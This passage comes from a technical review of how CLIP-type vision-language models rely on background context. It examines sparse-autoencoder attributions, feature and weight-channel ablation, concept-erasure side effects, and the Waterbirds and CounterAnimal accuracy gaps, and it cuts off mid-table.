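Here v_j is the fixed direction of part j, and a_j is the part's activation, or how strongly it appears in this picture. The constant b is the same for every picture, and ε is what the autoencoder does not reproduce.

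The parts have no names at first. To name one, the researchers collect the pictures that activate it most, average their vectors from a second, smaller CLIP-type model, and choose the name closest to that average from a long list. A concept bottleneck instead starts with names and then learns weights for them. Many parts are hard to name. Of the 17,455 parts active often enough to study in CLIP ViT-L/14, most had top pictures that did not look much alike, though strongly activated parts tended to be clearer.

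### How much each part adds to a score

The contribution of part j to category c is the amount the score would lose if the part were missing. Dreyer and colleagues estimate it from the slope of the score:

$$R_j(x,c)=s(x,c)-s(x,c)\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial s(x,c)}{\partial a_j}$$

If a small constant in CLIP's last normalisation step is ignored, this becomes

$$R_j\approx a_jk_j\Big[\cos(v'_j,t_c)-s(x,c)\,\cos\big(v'_j,\phi_I(x)\big)\Big]$$

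where v′_j is the part's direction after CLIP's final processing, t_c is the label's text vector, and k_j is a positive scaling factor.

The second term in the brackets can make a part's contribution negative even when the part slightly matches the text. Suppose a picture scores 0.27 for "freight truck", and its road and tree parts each have a cosine of 0.30 with the whole picture and a strength a_j k_j of 0.3. If the road's cosine with the truck text is 0.15, it contributes 0.3 × (0.15 − 0.081), or about 0.021. If the trees' cosine with the text is 0.05, they contribute about −0.009. Removing the trees would raise the score because they pull the picture's vector away from the text. Since a cosine ignores length, the estimated contributions of all the terms in the sum add up to roughly zero, so they are not percentages of the score.

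To test the estimates, the researchers removed the highest-ranked parts one by one and, in a separate test, added parts back to an empty vector. A simpler ranking without the second term did about as well in the first test but often worse in the second.

### Flagging unexpected parts

Dreyer and colleagues use two rules to search for unexpected parts of a model. One selects parts that are important to the model but match none of the expected names well. In ViT-L/14, this rule found parts for clip art, game renderings and watermarks.

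The other rule looks for parts that contribute more than usual. For each category, the researchers record the average contribution μ_j of a part over about 200 pictures of that category, along with its standard deviation σ_j. They then take pictures of other things that nevertheless score high for the category, and calculate

$$z=\frac{R_j(x,c)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

A person inspects any part with a z above 3. For example, if lettering normally adds 0.002 to a label's score, with a standard deviation of 0.001, but adds 0.008 in a picture of something else, z is 6.

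This search led to more than 220 failure cases of four kinds in CLIP ViT-B/16. The last column of the table shows how much a longer category name and sentence templates helped. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a random picture of the category scores higher than a random picture from the failure case, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Kind of failure | Cases | Example | Change in AUROC with fuller text |
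|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 76 | "crane", the bird or the machine | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | 78 | "Egyptian cat" | +0.055 |
| Text in the picture | 21 | letters or words in view | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | an object that often accompanies the category | −0.005 |

A fuller description can specify which crane the user means, but it did not help with spurious correlations, which made up only about a quarter of the cases. The researchers also tested 50 spurious features that earlier work had found in ImageNet. The 57 may include these 50, so the automatic search may have added few new ones.

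Zero-shot CLIP separated true pictures from spurious distractors better than linear classifiers trained on the same image features, but it did worse with ambiguous words and with text in pictures. Both results make sense, since a classifier trained on labelled pictures can learn whether "crane" means the bird or the machine, but it can also learn the peculiarities of the dataset. However, the choice of test pictures probably exaggerated both differences. The ambiguous cases came from pictures that had already misled zero-shot CLIP, and the 50 known spurious features were peculiarities of ImageNet, the dataset used to train the linear classifiers.

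Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise melanoma from the features of a CLIP model for skin pictures. Two of the most influential parts of the model for "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink background. To test the effect of this colour, the researchers doubled the red in the test pictures. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The edit also reddened the lesions themselves, so the background may not account for the whole change.

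### Switching features off

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, removed suspect parts and classified the pictures again. They trained autoencoders on the layers of CLIP ViT-B/32, with 49,152 parts, or features, in each. To choose which features to remove, they divided the training pictures into a set A that contained the spurious cue and a set B that did not. They then selected

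$$F=\{\,j:\ \text{mean}_A(f_j)>\text{mean}_B(f_j)+\tau\,\}$$

where f_j is the activation of feature j and τ is a threshold. Setting all the features in F to zero should weaken the cue.

They tuned τ on separate pictures under two settings. In the strict setting, they looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. In the relaxed setting, they prioritized the worst group and let other groups lose up to 4%. The two tasks were Waterbirds, which has pasted land and water backgrounds, and predicting gender in CelebA portraits, where blond hair is the spurious cue. The table gives the best result for each setting, in per cent.

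| Features removed | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, overall | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 22.4 | 92.8 | 77.8 |
| Strict setting | 69.0 | 24.6 | 93.6 | 81.1 |
| Relaxed setting | 70.1 | 36.6 | 94.7 | 86.7 |

Removing random features hardly changed worst-group accuracy, so the gains depended on which features the researchers removed. But the gains in the strict setting are small. Judging by the percentages, the worst groups appear to contain 642 birds and 180 portraits, so the gains would be 14 more birds and six more portraits classified correctly. These are also the best results of many attempts. On Waterbirds, the strict setting raised worst-group accuracy in five of 36 combinations of layer and autoencoder, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in the rest.

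Even the relaxed setting left almost two thirds of the worst Waterbirds group misclassified. Information about the background may remain in features below the threshold, or in the error ε. The method worked better on some pictures with misleading words on them. Joseph and colleagues removed 495 features linked to text, about 1% of the total, and raised accuracy on three test sets from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Backgrounds may be harder to isolate than writing because they vary more and share colours and textures with the objects.

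### Switching off directions in the weights

An autoencoder needs pictures to learn from, so its list of parts depends on them. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, look for the parts in CLIP's own weights instead. The attention mechanism in each layer consists of several heads, and for each head a matrix W determines what information it copies between patches. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into separate channels:

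$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Channel i detects the direction u_i in its input and adds the direction v_i, scaled by σ_i, to its output. Setting σ_i to zero removes that channel without changing the head's other channels.

The researchers describe each output direction as a mixture of five phrases from a vocabulary of over a million. One direction came out as "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california". A language model, GPT-5-mini, then read the phrases for all 4,096 directions in the last four layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14. It rated from 1 to 5 how closely each set related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers closed every channel with a rating of 3 or more. These are the Waterbirds results, in per cent:

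| Change to the model | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random channels closed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads removed | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background channels closed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 22.7 points without any training. Closing the same number of random channels slightly lowered accuracy, so the gain didn't come from pruning alone. An earlier method, which removes whole heads, achieved most of the gain, which suggests some heads carry mainly background information.

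The gain is larger than Joseph and colleagues' 14.2 points, but the two teams used different models with very different starting accuracies. Gentile and colleagues knew which cue to look for, since they asked GPT-5-mini specifically about backgrounds and locations. Their method needs no labelled pictures of birds, but this experiment doesn't test whether the method can discover an unknown cue.

### A name is not a cause

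A name such as "ocean beach" describes what a picture tends to show when a part of the model is active. That part could be active in every picture of a gull without affecting the model's answer. Switching it off tests this, because any answers that change must have depended on it. If accuracy then improves on gulls photographed over land, the part was causing errors in those pictures.

Switching off a direction does not prove that its label is correct. A direction labelled "ocean beach" might also carry information about the shape of a gull's wing, and switching it off would remove both kinds of information.

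The naming procedure can hide such mixtures. Gentile and colleagues choose the phrases one at a time, scoring each candidate on how well it explains the part of the direction that earlier phrases don't, and on how closely it resembles those phrases. The second criterion makes the description easier to read, but a direction that combines a beach with a wing could end up with five phrases about beaches. Without it, the phrases reproduced the directions more accurately but were less coherent. GPT-5-mini saw only the phrases, so its ratings could not account for what they left out. The ratings also depend on what it counts as background. For example, "barren trees in winter" could describe a background or the main subject of a photograph.

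Dreyer and colleagues label the model's parts using another CLIP-type model, which may have learned the same associations as the model under study. If the top pictures for a part all show trucks on roads, the labeling model may choose "truck" even though the part responds to the road. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that spurious correlations and ambiguous language may affect their labels.

### Whether removing one concept damages others

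Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, measured what else is lost when a concept is removed. They compared 16 ways of finding a concept's direction v in a picture's vector h, and removed the concept with

$$\bar h=h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

Pictures that never contained the concept should be unaffected. The benchmark's measure of collateral damage is therefore the accuracy lost on those pictures:

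$$\text{CD}=\text{accuracy with }h-\text{accuracy with }\bar h$$

The table shows results for DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, averaged over 39 attributes in CelebA. The task was again to predict gender, this time with a small trained classifier. The last column gives the highest cosine similarity between an attribute's direction and that of any other attribute.

| How the direction was found | AUROC for detecting the attribute | Collateral damage, points | Highest similarity to another direction |
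|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Difference between averages | 0.83 | 15.3 | 0.82 |
| AurA | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| AurA on autoencoder features | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The difference between averages detected the attribute as well as AurA, which weights each number in the vector by how well it detects the attribute, but one method did about 25 times as much damage as the other. So a direction that detects a concept well can still be a poor one to remove. The difference between averages includes everything that accompanies an attribute, so for lipstick it would probably include much of what distinguishes women from men. Joseph and colleagues' selection rule also compares averages, so it could pick up features that merely accompany the cue.

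Low damage is not enough either. In the last row, the directions for different attributes were almost identical, so removing one is very unlikely to have removed only that attribute. Another test used pairs of pictures with and without a watermark, and measured how much of the accuracy loss caused by the watermark remained after the watermark was removed from the vector. For one pair of categories, the support vector machine detected the watermark very well but left 69% of the loss, while a method that detected it much less reliably left only 15%.

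These results come from trained classifiers, so the amounts may differ for zero-shot CLIP, but they are relevant to the Waterbirds gains above. Zaigrajew and colleagues classed Waterbirds as low quality for their purpose because its two backgrounds are opposites. Removing "land" also removes "water", so damage to an unrelated concept is hard to see with this dataset.

### Searching without a classification task

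Worst-group accuracy requires categories and correct labels, but someone searching a photo library has neither. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look instead at which pictures a model ranks highest for a query. One model writes a caption for every picture, and a language model extracts the things mentioned, such as "window" or "smiling". After merging words with the same meaning, the method calculates for each item e

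$$\Delta(e)=\text{share of top-ranked pictures with }e-\text{share of all pictures with }e$$

It reports items whose shift stays clearly above or below zero when the pictures are resampled 1,000 times. For the query "person" in a collection of faces, the vision-language model AIMv2 over-represented smiling faces by 12.3 points and Asian women by 18.7. The researchers checked 15 such shifts, found in several models, on a second collection of faces. Fourteen had the same direction, which is good evidence that the shifts don't depend on one set of photographs.

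The captioning model makes mistakes, but Parent and colleagues prove that these need not reverse the result. If it mentions an item in a share α of the pictures that contain it and a share β of those that don't, the expected shift is

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, a true shift of 20 points would be measured as 14. The proof assumes that the error rates are the same in the top-ranked pictures as in the full set. Suppose forks appear in 30% of both, but the captioning model wrongly detects a fork in 25% of the fork-free pictures that look most like apple pie, compared with 10% of fork-free pictures overall. The measured shift would then be 10.5 points, even though the true shift is zero. Such errors are plausible because captioning models also learn from pictures and text.

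The other evidence is less direct. On Waterbirds, the method extracted words such as "water" and "forest" from the captions. This confirms that the captions describe the backgrounds, but not that CLIP relies on those backgrounds. Parent and colleagues also used CLIP's similarity to 16 of the extracted items to predict which pictures would rank in the top 5%, with an average AUROC of 0.93. But CLIP's similarity scores also determine the ranking, and Schmalwasser and colleagues used random vectors to show how much information arbitrary directions can preserve. Other methods using 16 features usually did worse, so the choice of items probably helped, but a test with 16 random words would show how much.

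The method also doesn't separate parts of an object from its surroundings. For the query "TV", it could return both "flat-screen" and "cabinet", and a person would still have to decide which is a context cue and whether it does harm.

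## Comparing accuracy on usual and unusual backgrounds

The most direct way to check whether a context cue does harm is to sort labelled pictures by background and compare the model's accuracy on each group. This requires no access to the model's internals and no edited pictures. But photographs with different backgrounds usually differ in other ways too, and researchers disagree about how much of the accuracy gap comes from the background.

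### Two measures and an early test

Let A(c, b) be the percentage of pictures of category c on background b that the model classifies correctly. The accuracy gap for a category is

$$G_c=A(c,\text{usual})-A(c,\text{unusual})$$

and worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure over all combinations of category and background:

$$\text{WGA}=\min_{c,b}A(c,b)$$

The accuracy gap and worst-group accuracy can lead to different conclusions about a model. A model that is right 40% of the time on every combination of object and background has no gap, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%.

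Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, allows both measurements. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested OpenAI's CLIP on it without any training on the dataset. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Bird | On water | On land | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3 | 70.1 | 18.2 |
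| Landbirds | 90.5 | 99.1 | 8.6 |

The four accuracies average 87.0%, but worst-group accuracy is 70.1%.

Both kinds of bird appear on both backgrounds. Changing the background from water to land lowered accuracy on waterbirds and raised it on landbirds, so the background made the classifier more likely to predict the matching label. If land simply made birds harder to see, accuracy would have fallen for both kinds. Because the birds are pasted in, their poses and plumage should not depend on the scene behind them.

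The size of the effect varies widely between tests. Ranasinghe and colleagues trained their own CLIP model on far fewer pictures, and its accuracy on each kind of bird fell by about 32 points when the background didn't match. In the experiments described earlier, zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 22.4% to 47.9%. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 83.6% for a CLIP ViT-L/14, the same design that scored 47.9% in Gentile and colleagues' test.

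Label wording may be one reason worst-group accuracy differs between papers. The word "waterbird", like "mountain bike", contains the name of a background, so a label that uses it may match any picture of water. Worst-group figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and the change from each paper's baseline is more informative.

### Building CounterAnimal from ordinary photographs

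CLIP's results on pasted birds may not hold for ordinary photographs. To test this, Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal from photographs on iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife sightings. They collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal and discarded those that were mislabelled, damaged or ambiguous, or in which the animal was largely hidden or too small in the frame. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand with 14 terms, such as "grass", "snow", "sky" and "road".

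In the last step, a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, classified the pictures by choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet categories. The researchers kept an animal if the model's accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. Pictures with the highest-accuracy background became the animal's "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became its "hard" group. The final dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard pictures.

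The table gives the selecting model's accuracy, in per cent, for six of the animals. "Ice bear" is ImageNet's name for the polar bear. The last column gives the gap for a CLIP model of the same size trained on a larger dataset, LAION-2B.

| Animal | Easy group | Hard group | Gap | Gap, LAION-2B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice bear | snow, 97.62 | grass, 70.91 | 26.71 | 19.67 |
| Vulture | sky, 87.76 | tree, 41.84 | 45.92 | 20.41 |
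| Dung beetle | earth, 56.92 | hand, 17.02 | 39.90 | 30.57 |
| Flamingo | water, 79.70 | sky, 55.45 | 24.25 | 19.02 |
| Arctic fox | snow, 67.48 | grass, 26.05 | 41.43 | 56.20 |
| Water snake | water, 68.87 | ground, 1.23 | 67.65 | 55.57 |

The water snake has the largest gap of all 45 animals for the selecting model. Its easy background is water, which is also part of its name. Without the water, little may distinguish it from the other snakes among the 1,000 categories.

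Averaged over the 45 animals, the selecting model scored 67.1% on the easy pictures and 37.0% on the hard ones, a gap of 30.2 points. Wang and colleagues kept only animals that showed a gap, so this average does not describe animals in general.

Picking the best and worst backgrounds also exaggerates the gap. Suppose an animal has four backgrounds with 146 pictures each, about the average group size in CounterAnimal, and the model's true accuracy is 60% on all of them. The highest and lowest measured accuracies would still differ by about eight points on average, by chance. The animal would often pass the five-point test even though its background had no effect.

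Six or seven points of the original 30.2-point gap seem to be specific to the selecting model and its prompt. CLIP models of the same size trained on LAION-2B and on OpenAI's data had average gaps of 24.2 and 23.5 points. The selecting model's gap also fell to 23.5 points when Wang and colleagues replaced their single prompt template with OpenAI's 80. They concluded that their selection had overfitted mainly to the prompt.

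Selection by one model does not fully explain the remaining gap. The LAION-2B model did better on the easy background for all 45 animals, and OpenAI's model did for 43. Hyenas were one of the two exceptions for OpenAI's model, which recognised 76.6% of them on grass and 80.0% on roads. Another CLIP model recognised 75.7% of beavers in water and 85.0% on grass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may have overfitted for hyenas and beavers.

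### Comparison with ImageNet-trained models

Wang and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. These had smaller gaps than CLIP models of the same architecture, although CLIP usually does better on other robustness tests. The table gives results, in per cent, for six ViT-B/16 models. The last column covers a second dataset, CounterAnimal-I, for which the researchers used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to select the easy and hard groups.

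| Training | Easy | Hard | Gap | Gap on CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 | 18.42 |
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 73.08 | 56.56 | 16.52 | 17.10 |
| CLIP, LAION-400M | 73.11 | 52.17 | 20.94 | 20.49 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 73.18 | 53.18 | 20.00 | 16.53 |
| CLIP, DataComp-1B | 80.36 | 64.24 | 16.12 | 16.23 |
| CLIP, DFN-2B | 85.03 | 70.61 | 14.42 | 14.64 |

A model with higher accuracy often has a smaller gap because it makes fewer mistakes. But the CLIP model trained on DFN-2B, a filtered web dataset, matched the ImageNet model on the easy pictures, and its accuracy fell 4.4 points more on the hard ones.

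The choice of pictures matters more. CounterAnimal consists of groups of pictures on which a CLIP model did unusually well or badly, so other CLIP models are likely to have larger gaps on it than models trained in another way. CounterAnimal-I, which Wang and colleagues describe in an appendix, reverses this bias. On that dataset, the ImageNet transformer's gap almost doubled to 18.4 points, which was larger than the gaps of four of the five CLIP models.

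Wang and colleagues expected this reversal. They argue that different training data contain different spurious correlations, so a test for CLIP needs pictures chosen with CLIP. For nine animals, they list the easy and hard backgrounds chosen with each of the two models. The easy background was the same for eight of the nine animals, but the hard one mostly differed.

The reply supports a narrower claim than "CLIP relies on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do". The average gap of the five CLIP models was 17.6 points on CounterAnimal and 17.0 on CounterAnimal-I, so selection by a CLIP model did little to enlarge it. But selection by CLIP made the ImageNet model's gap look much smaller than selection by an ImageNet model did. Averaging the two datasets gives rough neutral estimates of 14.2 points for the ImageNet model and 17.3 for CLIP, which reduces the difference between them from 7.6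 points to 3.1. The same calculation for ViT-B/32, without the selecting model, gives 19.2 and 21.5.

Even this smaller difference may have a cause other than backgrounds. The ImageNet models learned from labelled examples of the same 1,000 categories, including many similar animals, whereas CLIP had to distinguish them using the category names. If the hard pictures mainly require telling similar animals apart, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, the ImageNet models have an advantage unrelated to context.

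### The counter group in few-shot adaptation

Tian and colleagues made a similar comparison for models adapted on a few labelled pictures. For each category, their counter group consists of the test pictures without that category's spurious attributes. The table gives the accuracy of PromptSRC, in per cent, before any correction for spurious attributes. PromptSRC is a prompt-tuning method that keeps the adapted model close to the original CLIP.

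| Dataset | Full test set | Counter group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72.46 | 63.06 | 9.40 |
| Aircraft models | 39.72 | 21.35 | 18.37 |

For aircraft, the adapted model lost almost half its accuracy. These groups depend on what the pictures contain, whereas the groups in CounterAnimal depend on how often a model misclassified the pictures.

The differences in the table understate the contrast, because the full test set includes the counter group. If a share q of the test pictures contains a spurious attribute, then

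$$A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{counter}}=\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{counter}}}{q}$$

where A_with is the accuracy on pictures that contain one. Tian and colleagues found such attributes in 62.48% of ImageNet pictures and 47.97% of aircraft pictures. If these shares also hold for the test sets, the model was about 15 points more accurate on ImageNet pictures with a spurious attribute than on those without one. For aircraft, the difference was about 38 points.

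But the counter group may also contain a different mix of categories, which can create an accuracy gap even when context has no effect. Suppose a test has two categories with 100 pictures each, and the model is right on 90% of one and 50% of the other, whatever the background. Its overall accuracy is 70%. If 80 pictures of the easy category contain a spurious attribute but only 20 of the difficult category do, the counter group of pictures without the attribute has 20 easy and 80 difficult pictures. Accuracy there is 58%, which is 12 points lower. Averaging accuracy by category, as CounterAnimal's main results do, avoids this problem.

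The objects themselves can also look different on usual and unusual backgrounds. If "runway" and "sky" are among the spurious attributes of an airliner, a picture with neither is likely to be a close-up or a view inside a hangar, and may not show the features that distinguish one aircraft model from another. To separate this difference from the effect of context, researchers could compare pictures in which the objects match in viewpoint, size and visible parts.

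### How much of the gap the background explains

Wang and colleagues use the gap in accuracy between CounterAnimal's easy and hard backgrounds to measure how much CLIP relies on backgrounds, but their list of backgrounds suggests that the animals often look different too. Grass is the easy background for 15 animals and the hard one for 11, so it is not difficult in general. Trees are the hard background for ten animals and the easy one for only two, perhaps because branches hide parts of the animals, although the researchers discarded the photos where this was worst.

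The sky is the hard background for four birds, including the flamingo and the pelican, which look different in flight. Ptarmigans and Arctic foxes are typically white in winter and brown in summer, so animals photographed on grass are often a different colour from those photographed in snow. This colour difference may explain why CLIP did better on Arctic foxes in snow, even though Wang and colleagues' web search found them slightly more often on grass.

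Agarwal and colleagues challenge the background explanation more directly. They used their heat-map method, Cluster-based Concept Importance, to sort the errors of a CLIP ViT-B/16 on CounterAnimal. The model was wrong on 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Background-driven errors accounted for 6.23% in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group. They conclude that most failures have other causes, chiefly confusion between similar animals.

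They do not state whether these percentages are shares of the errors or of all pictures. The percentages are almost certainly shares of the errors, because the matching figure for confusions between similar categories is 60.4%, which is higher than either error rate. Multiplying each share by the corresponding error rate gives background-driven errors on 2.0% of easy pictures and 3.4% of hard ones. This increase of 1.4 points is about a tenth of the gap. If the percentages were shares of all pictures, the increase would be 1.0 point, or 7% of the gap.

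This probably underestimates the background's effect because, as with COVAR, the sorting rule can miss a background that tips a close decision. The following invented example shows how, assuming that each region simply adds to a label's score:

| Part of the picture | Adds to "vulture" | Adds to "kite" |
|---|---|---|
| The bird | 0.200 | 0.195 |
| Sky behind it | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Tree behind it | 0.015 | 0.025 |

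Against the sky, the classifier predicts "vulture" by 0.230 to 0.210. Against the tree, it predicts "kite", another bird of prey, by 0.220 to 0.215. Only the background has changed, but the bird still supplies 89% of the score for the wrong label, so the method would count the mistake as foreground-driven and probably as a confusion between similar animals.

Close decisions like this seem common. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 ranked the correct label first for 56.6% of the hard pictures in Wang and colleagues' test and among its top five for 88.2%. On the easy pictures, the figures were 73.1% and 94.7%. The gap between easy and hard pictures shrank from 16.5 points to 6.5 when any of the top five answers counted. Many of the errors could therefore come from small shifts in score, though a change in the animal's pose could cause such shifts as easily as a change of background.

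Rubinstein and colleagues tested the background's influence by removing it. They used a segmentation model to outline the objects in each photograph. For each outline, they turned everything outside it grey and enlarged what was left. They then chose one outline per photograph and had CLIP classify the resulting image. If the background caused the whole gap in accuracy between the easy and hard groups, removing it should have made their accuracy roughly equal.

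| Model and treatment | Gap, original pictures | Gap after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, grey background | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| AlphaCLIP ViT-L/14, outline supplied | 17.0 | 15.2 |

With grey backgrounds, the gap fell by 6.5 points, or 43%. AlphaCLIP is a version of CLIP that also takes an outline of the region to focus on. Its gap fell by only 11%, but it still receives the background, so this result is little help in estimating how much of the gap the background causes.

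Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that backgrounds help make the hard pictures hard but may not be the main reason. They suggest that the easy pictures may be easier by 8 to 10 points for other reasons.

The procedure behind these results used the true label to choose the outline, which is a weakness. It picked the region that gave the correct answer the highest probability, which could in principle be the water around a bird instead of the bird. But when an ensemble of five CLIP models chose the outline without the label, the gap was almost the same, at 8.8 points.

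The remaining 8.5-point gap may still include some influence from the background. Outlines from a less accurate segmentation method reduced the gap only to 12.7 points, so more accurate outlines than those in the main test might reduce it further. An outline can also preserve the shape of a branch or hand in front of the animal.

However, cropping makes the animal larger, which helps most when the animal was small in the original picture. If the hard group has more such pictures, part of the 6.5-point reduction comes from the enlargement. Researchers could check this by cropping the same pictures without turning the background grey.

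The estimates of a tenth and 43% differ partly because they measure different things. Agarwal and colleagues count errors in which the background was the most important region, while Rubinstein and colleagues measure the effect of removing it. The grey-background result is better evidence about the cause of the gap because it can capture cases like the vulture and the kite. But it leaves more than half of the gap unexplained, so a drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal should not count as a direct measure of reliance on context.

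### Correct answers that rest on context

Any method based on analysing only errors will miss the images in which context helped the classifier. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, but the heat map highlighted the surrounding water.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 80 of 100 water ouzels photographed in streams, and 30 of those answers depend on the water. The 20 errors might all be confusions with other small birds, with the heat map highlighting the bird. On dry land, the model would misclassify 30 more ouzels as other small birds, and those errors might also seem to come from the foreground. Someone sorting the errors by apparent cause would then attribute none of the 30-point drop in accuracy to the background, even though the missing water caused all of it.

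The accuracy gap includes these lost answers, but it doesn't show which correct answers on the usual background could be lost on another. To find them, researchers could turn the background grey in pictures that the model classifies correctly and count the answers that change. They would also need to crop and enlarge the same pictures with the background left in place, because cropping can change an answer too.

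## Adding and removing context words in the text prompts

Context can also affect a prediction through the label's text. A researcher can add or delete words in that text without changing the images, which avoids the side effects of masking and editing. The results depend on how the model uses the words. Deleting context words made two few-shot methods more accurate and two zero-shot methods less accurate.

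### Deleting the words from few-shot methods

Tian and colleagues manually deleted every attribute they judged spurious from the attribute pools of CPL and ArGue, which removed less than 7% of each pool. They compared the full and reduced pools on four datasets: aircraft models, scenes, flowers and textures. The models had labelled training pictures for the base categories only. The table's last column covers the counter group, which consists of the test pictures without their category's spurious attributes. All figures are percentages.

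| Method and attribute pool | Base categories | New categories | New categories, counter group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPL, full pool | 75.79 | 65.30 | 45.86 |
| CPL, context words deleted | 76.18 | 67.66 | 53.54 |
| ArGue, full pool | 75.53 | 66.07 | 44.70 |
| ArGue, language model told to describe only the object | 75.58 | 66.33 | 45.95 |
| ArGue, context words deleted | 75.85 | 67.69 | 52.38 |

Deleting context words raised accuracy on new categories by 2.4 points for CPL and 1.6 for ArGue, and both methods improved on all four datasets. The instruction to describe only the object left most of the context words in ArGue's pool and raised accuracy by less than 0.3 points. On the counter group, deletion raised accuracy by 7.7 points with either method.

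The difference between the last two columns suggests that deletion also lowered accuracy on pictures with the usual context. With ArGue on flowers, accuracy on the counter group rose by 7.1 points. Tian and colleagues found no spurious attribute in about 36.5% of flower pictures, so this gain alone should have raised overall accuracy by 2.6 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 0.8 points, so the pictures with the usual context must have lost about 2.9 points. The same calculation gives a loss for seven of the eight combinations of method and dataset. These estimates are rough because the counts cover whole datasets, not just the new categories. For scenes, the counts would even imply an accuracy slightly above 100% on pictures with context.

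The experiment also lacks a control that deletes the same number of core attributes at random, which matters because using fewer attributes can help by itself. In *ArGue*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 write 15 attributes per category and kept only three, chosen for variety and for how well they matched the pictures. This raised average accuracy on new categories across 11 datasets from 77.57% to 78.07%.

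The ArGue model in the deletion experiment had probably already learned to discount backgrounds to some extent, since its scores match those of a variant trained with a "negative prompt". This prompt is the phrase "the background of a" placed before each category's name, and training pushes the model to give every category the same probability when the labels contain it. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that this raised accuracy on the four ImageNet variants by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Deleting the context words still helped, so the negative prompt had not removed all their influence.

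### Tests on other kinds of pictures

The new categories come from the same datasets as the base ones. An aircraft model from the new categories still appears on a runway or in the sky, so the gains above don't show how well the method works when backgrounds change.

Another experiment comes closer by using the four ImageNet variants. Tian and colleagues deleted the spurious attributes of one category at a time from CPL and recorded the change in accuracy on that category, averaged over the variants. They report that deletions chosen by Spurious Attribute Probing worked as well as those chosen by hand, and sometimes better, but they plot the results by category and give no overall figure. Accuracy on a single category can also overstate the benefit. Deleting "road" from the truck's description may raise the truck score on images of other vehicles too, and this test doesn't count the vans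 that the model then classifies as trucks.

Results for whole datasets do count such errors. The table shows how accuracy changed, in points, when Spurious Attribute Probing supplied the attribute pool.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | +0.22 | +1.21 | +1.09 | +0.51 | +0.98 |
| ArGue | +0.30 | +0.45 | +0.69 | +1.01 | +0.42 |

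The gains are small but consistent, and larger on the variants than on ImageNet. The context words may not account for all of them, because the procedure rebuilds the whole pool, with core attributes that GPT-4V wrote after seeing the pictures. CPL gained most on ImageNetV2, but changed backgrounds probably do not explain that gain, because ImageNetV2's pictures come from nearly the same source as ImageNet's.

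### Deleting the words without training

DCLIP and CuPL are zero-shot methods that use a language model to describe each category. DCLIP adds short descriptors to the category name, as in "waffle, which has a round shape", and averages their scores. CuPL uses full sentences. Tian and colleagues deleted the spurious attributes from both methods' descriptions and tested them on seven datasets, including ImageNet-A.

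| Method | Average, all descriptions | Average, context deleted | ImageNet-A, all descriptions | ImageNet-A, context deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLIP | 66.58 | 65.83 | 49.88 | 49.30 |
| CuPL | 67.69 | 66.79 | 50.14 | 49.28 |

Accuracy fell for both methods on every dataset. CLIP with category names alone averaged 65.42%, so after deletion DCLIP lost about 65% of its advantage over plain CLIP, and CuPL lost about 40%. These averages come from the paper's table, which matches the results for individual datasets. The averages in the paper's text are about 3.3 points lower, but the drop would be almost the same with either set.

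The accuracy drop on ImageNet-A may occur because its objects still tend to appear in their usual contexts. Earlier networks misclassified all of the dataset's photographs, but nobody selected them for unusual backgrounds, so a fork may still be good evidence for a pie.

### Why both results can hold

A zero-shot model's encoders stay fixed, so deleting a context word changes only the label's text. The effect depends on the image. In the invented example below, the label "truck" has four descriptors, including "on a road", and the rival label "delivery van" has no context words.

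| Picture | "On a road" | Mean of the other three | Truck, all four | Truck, road deleted | Van |
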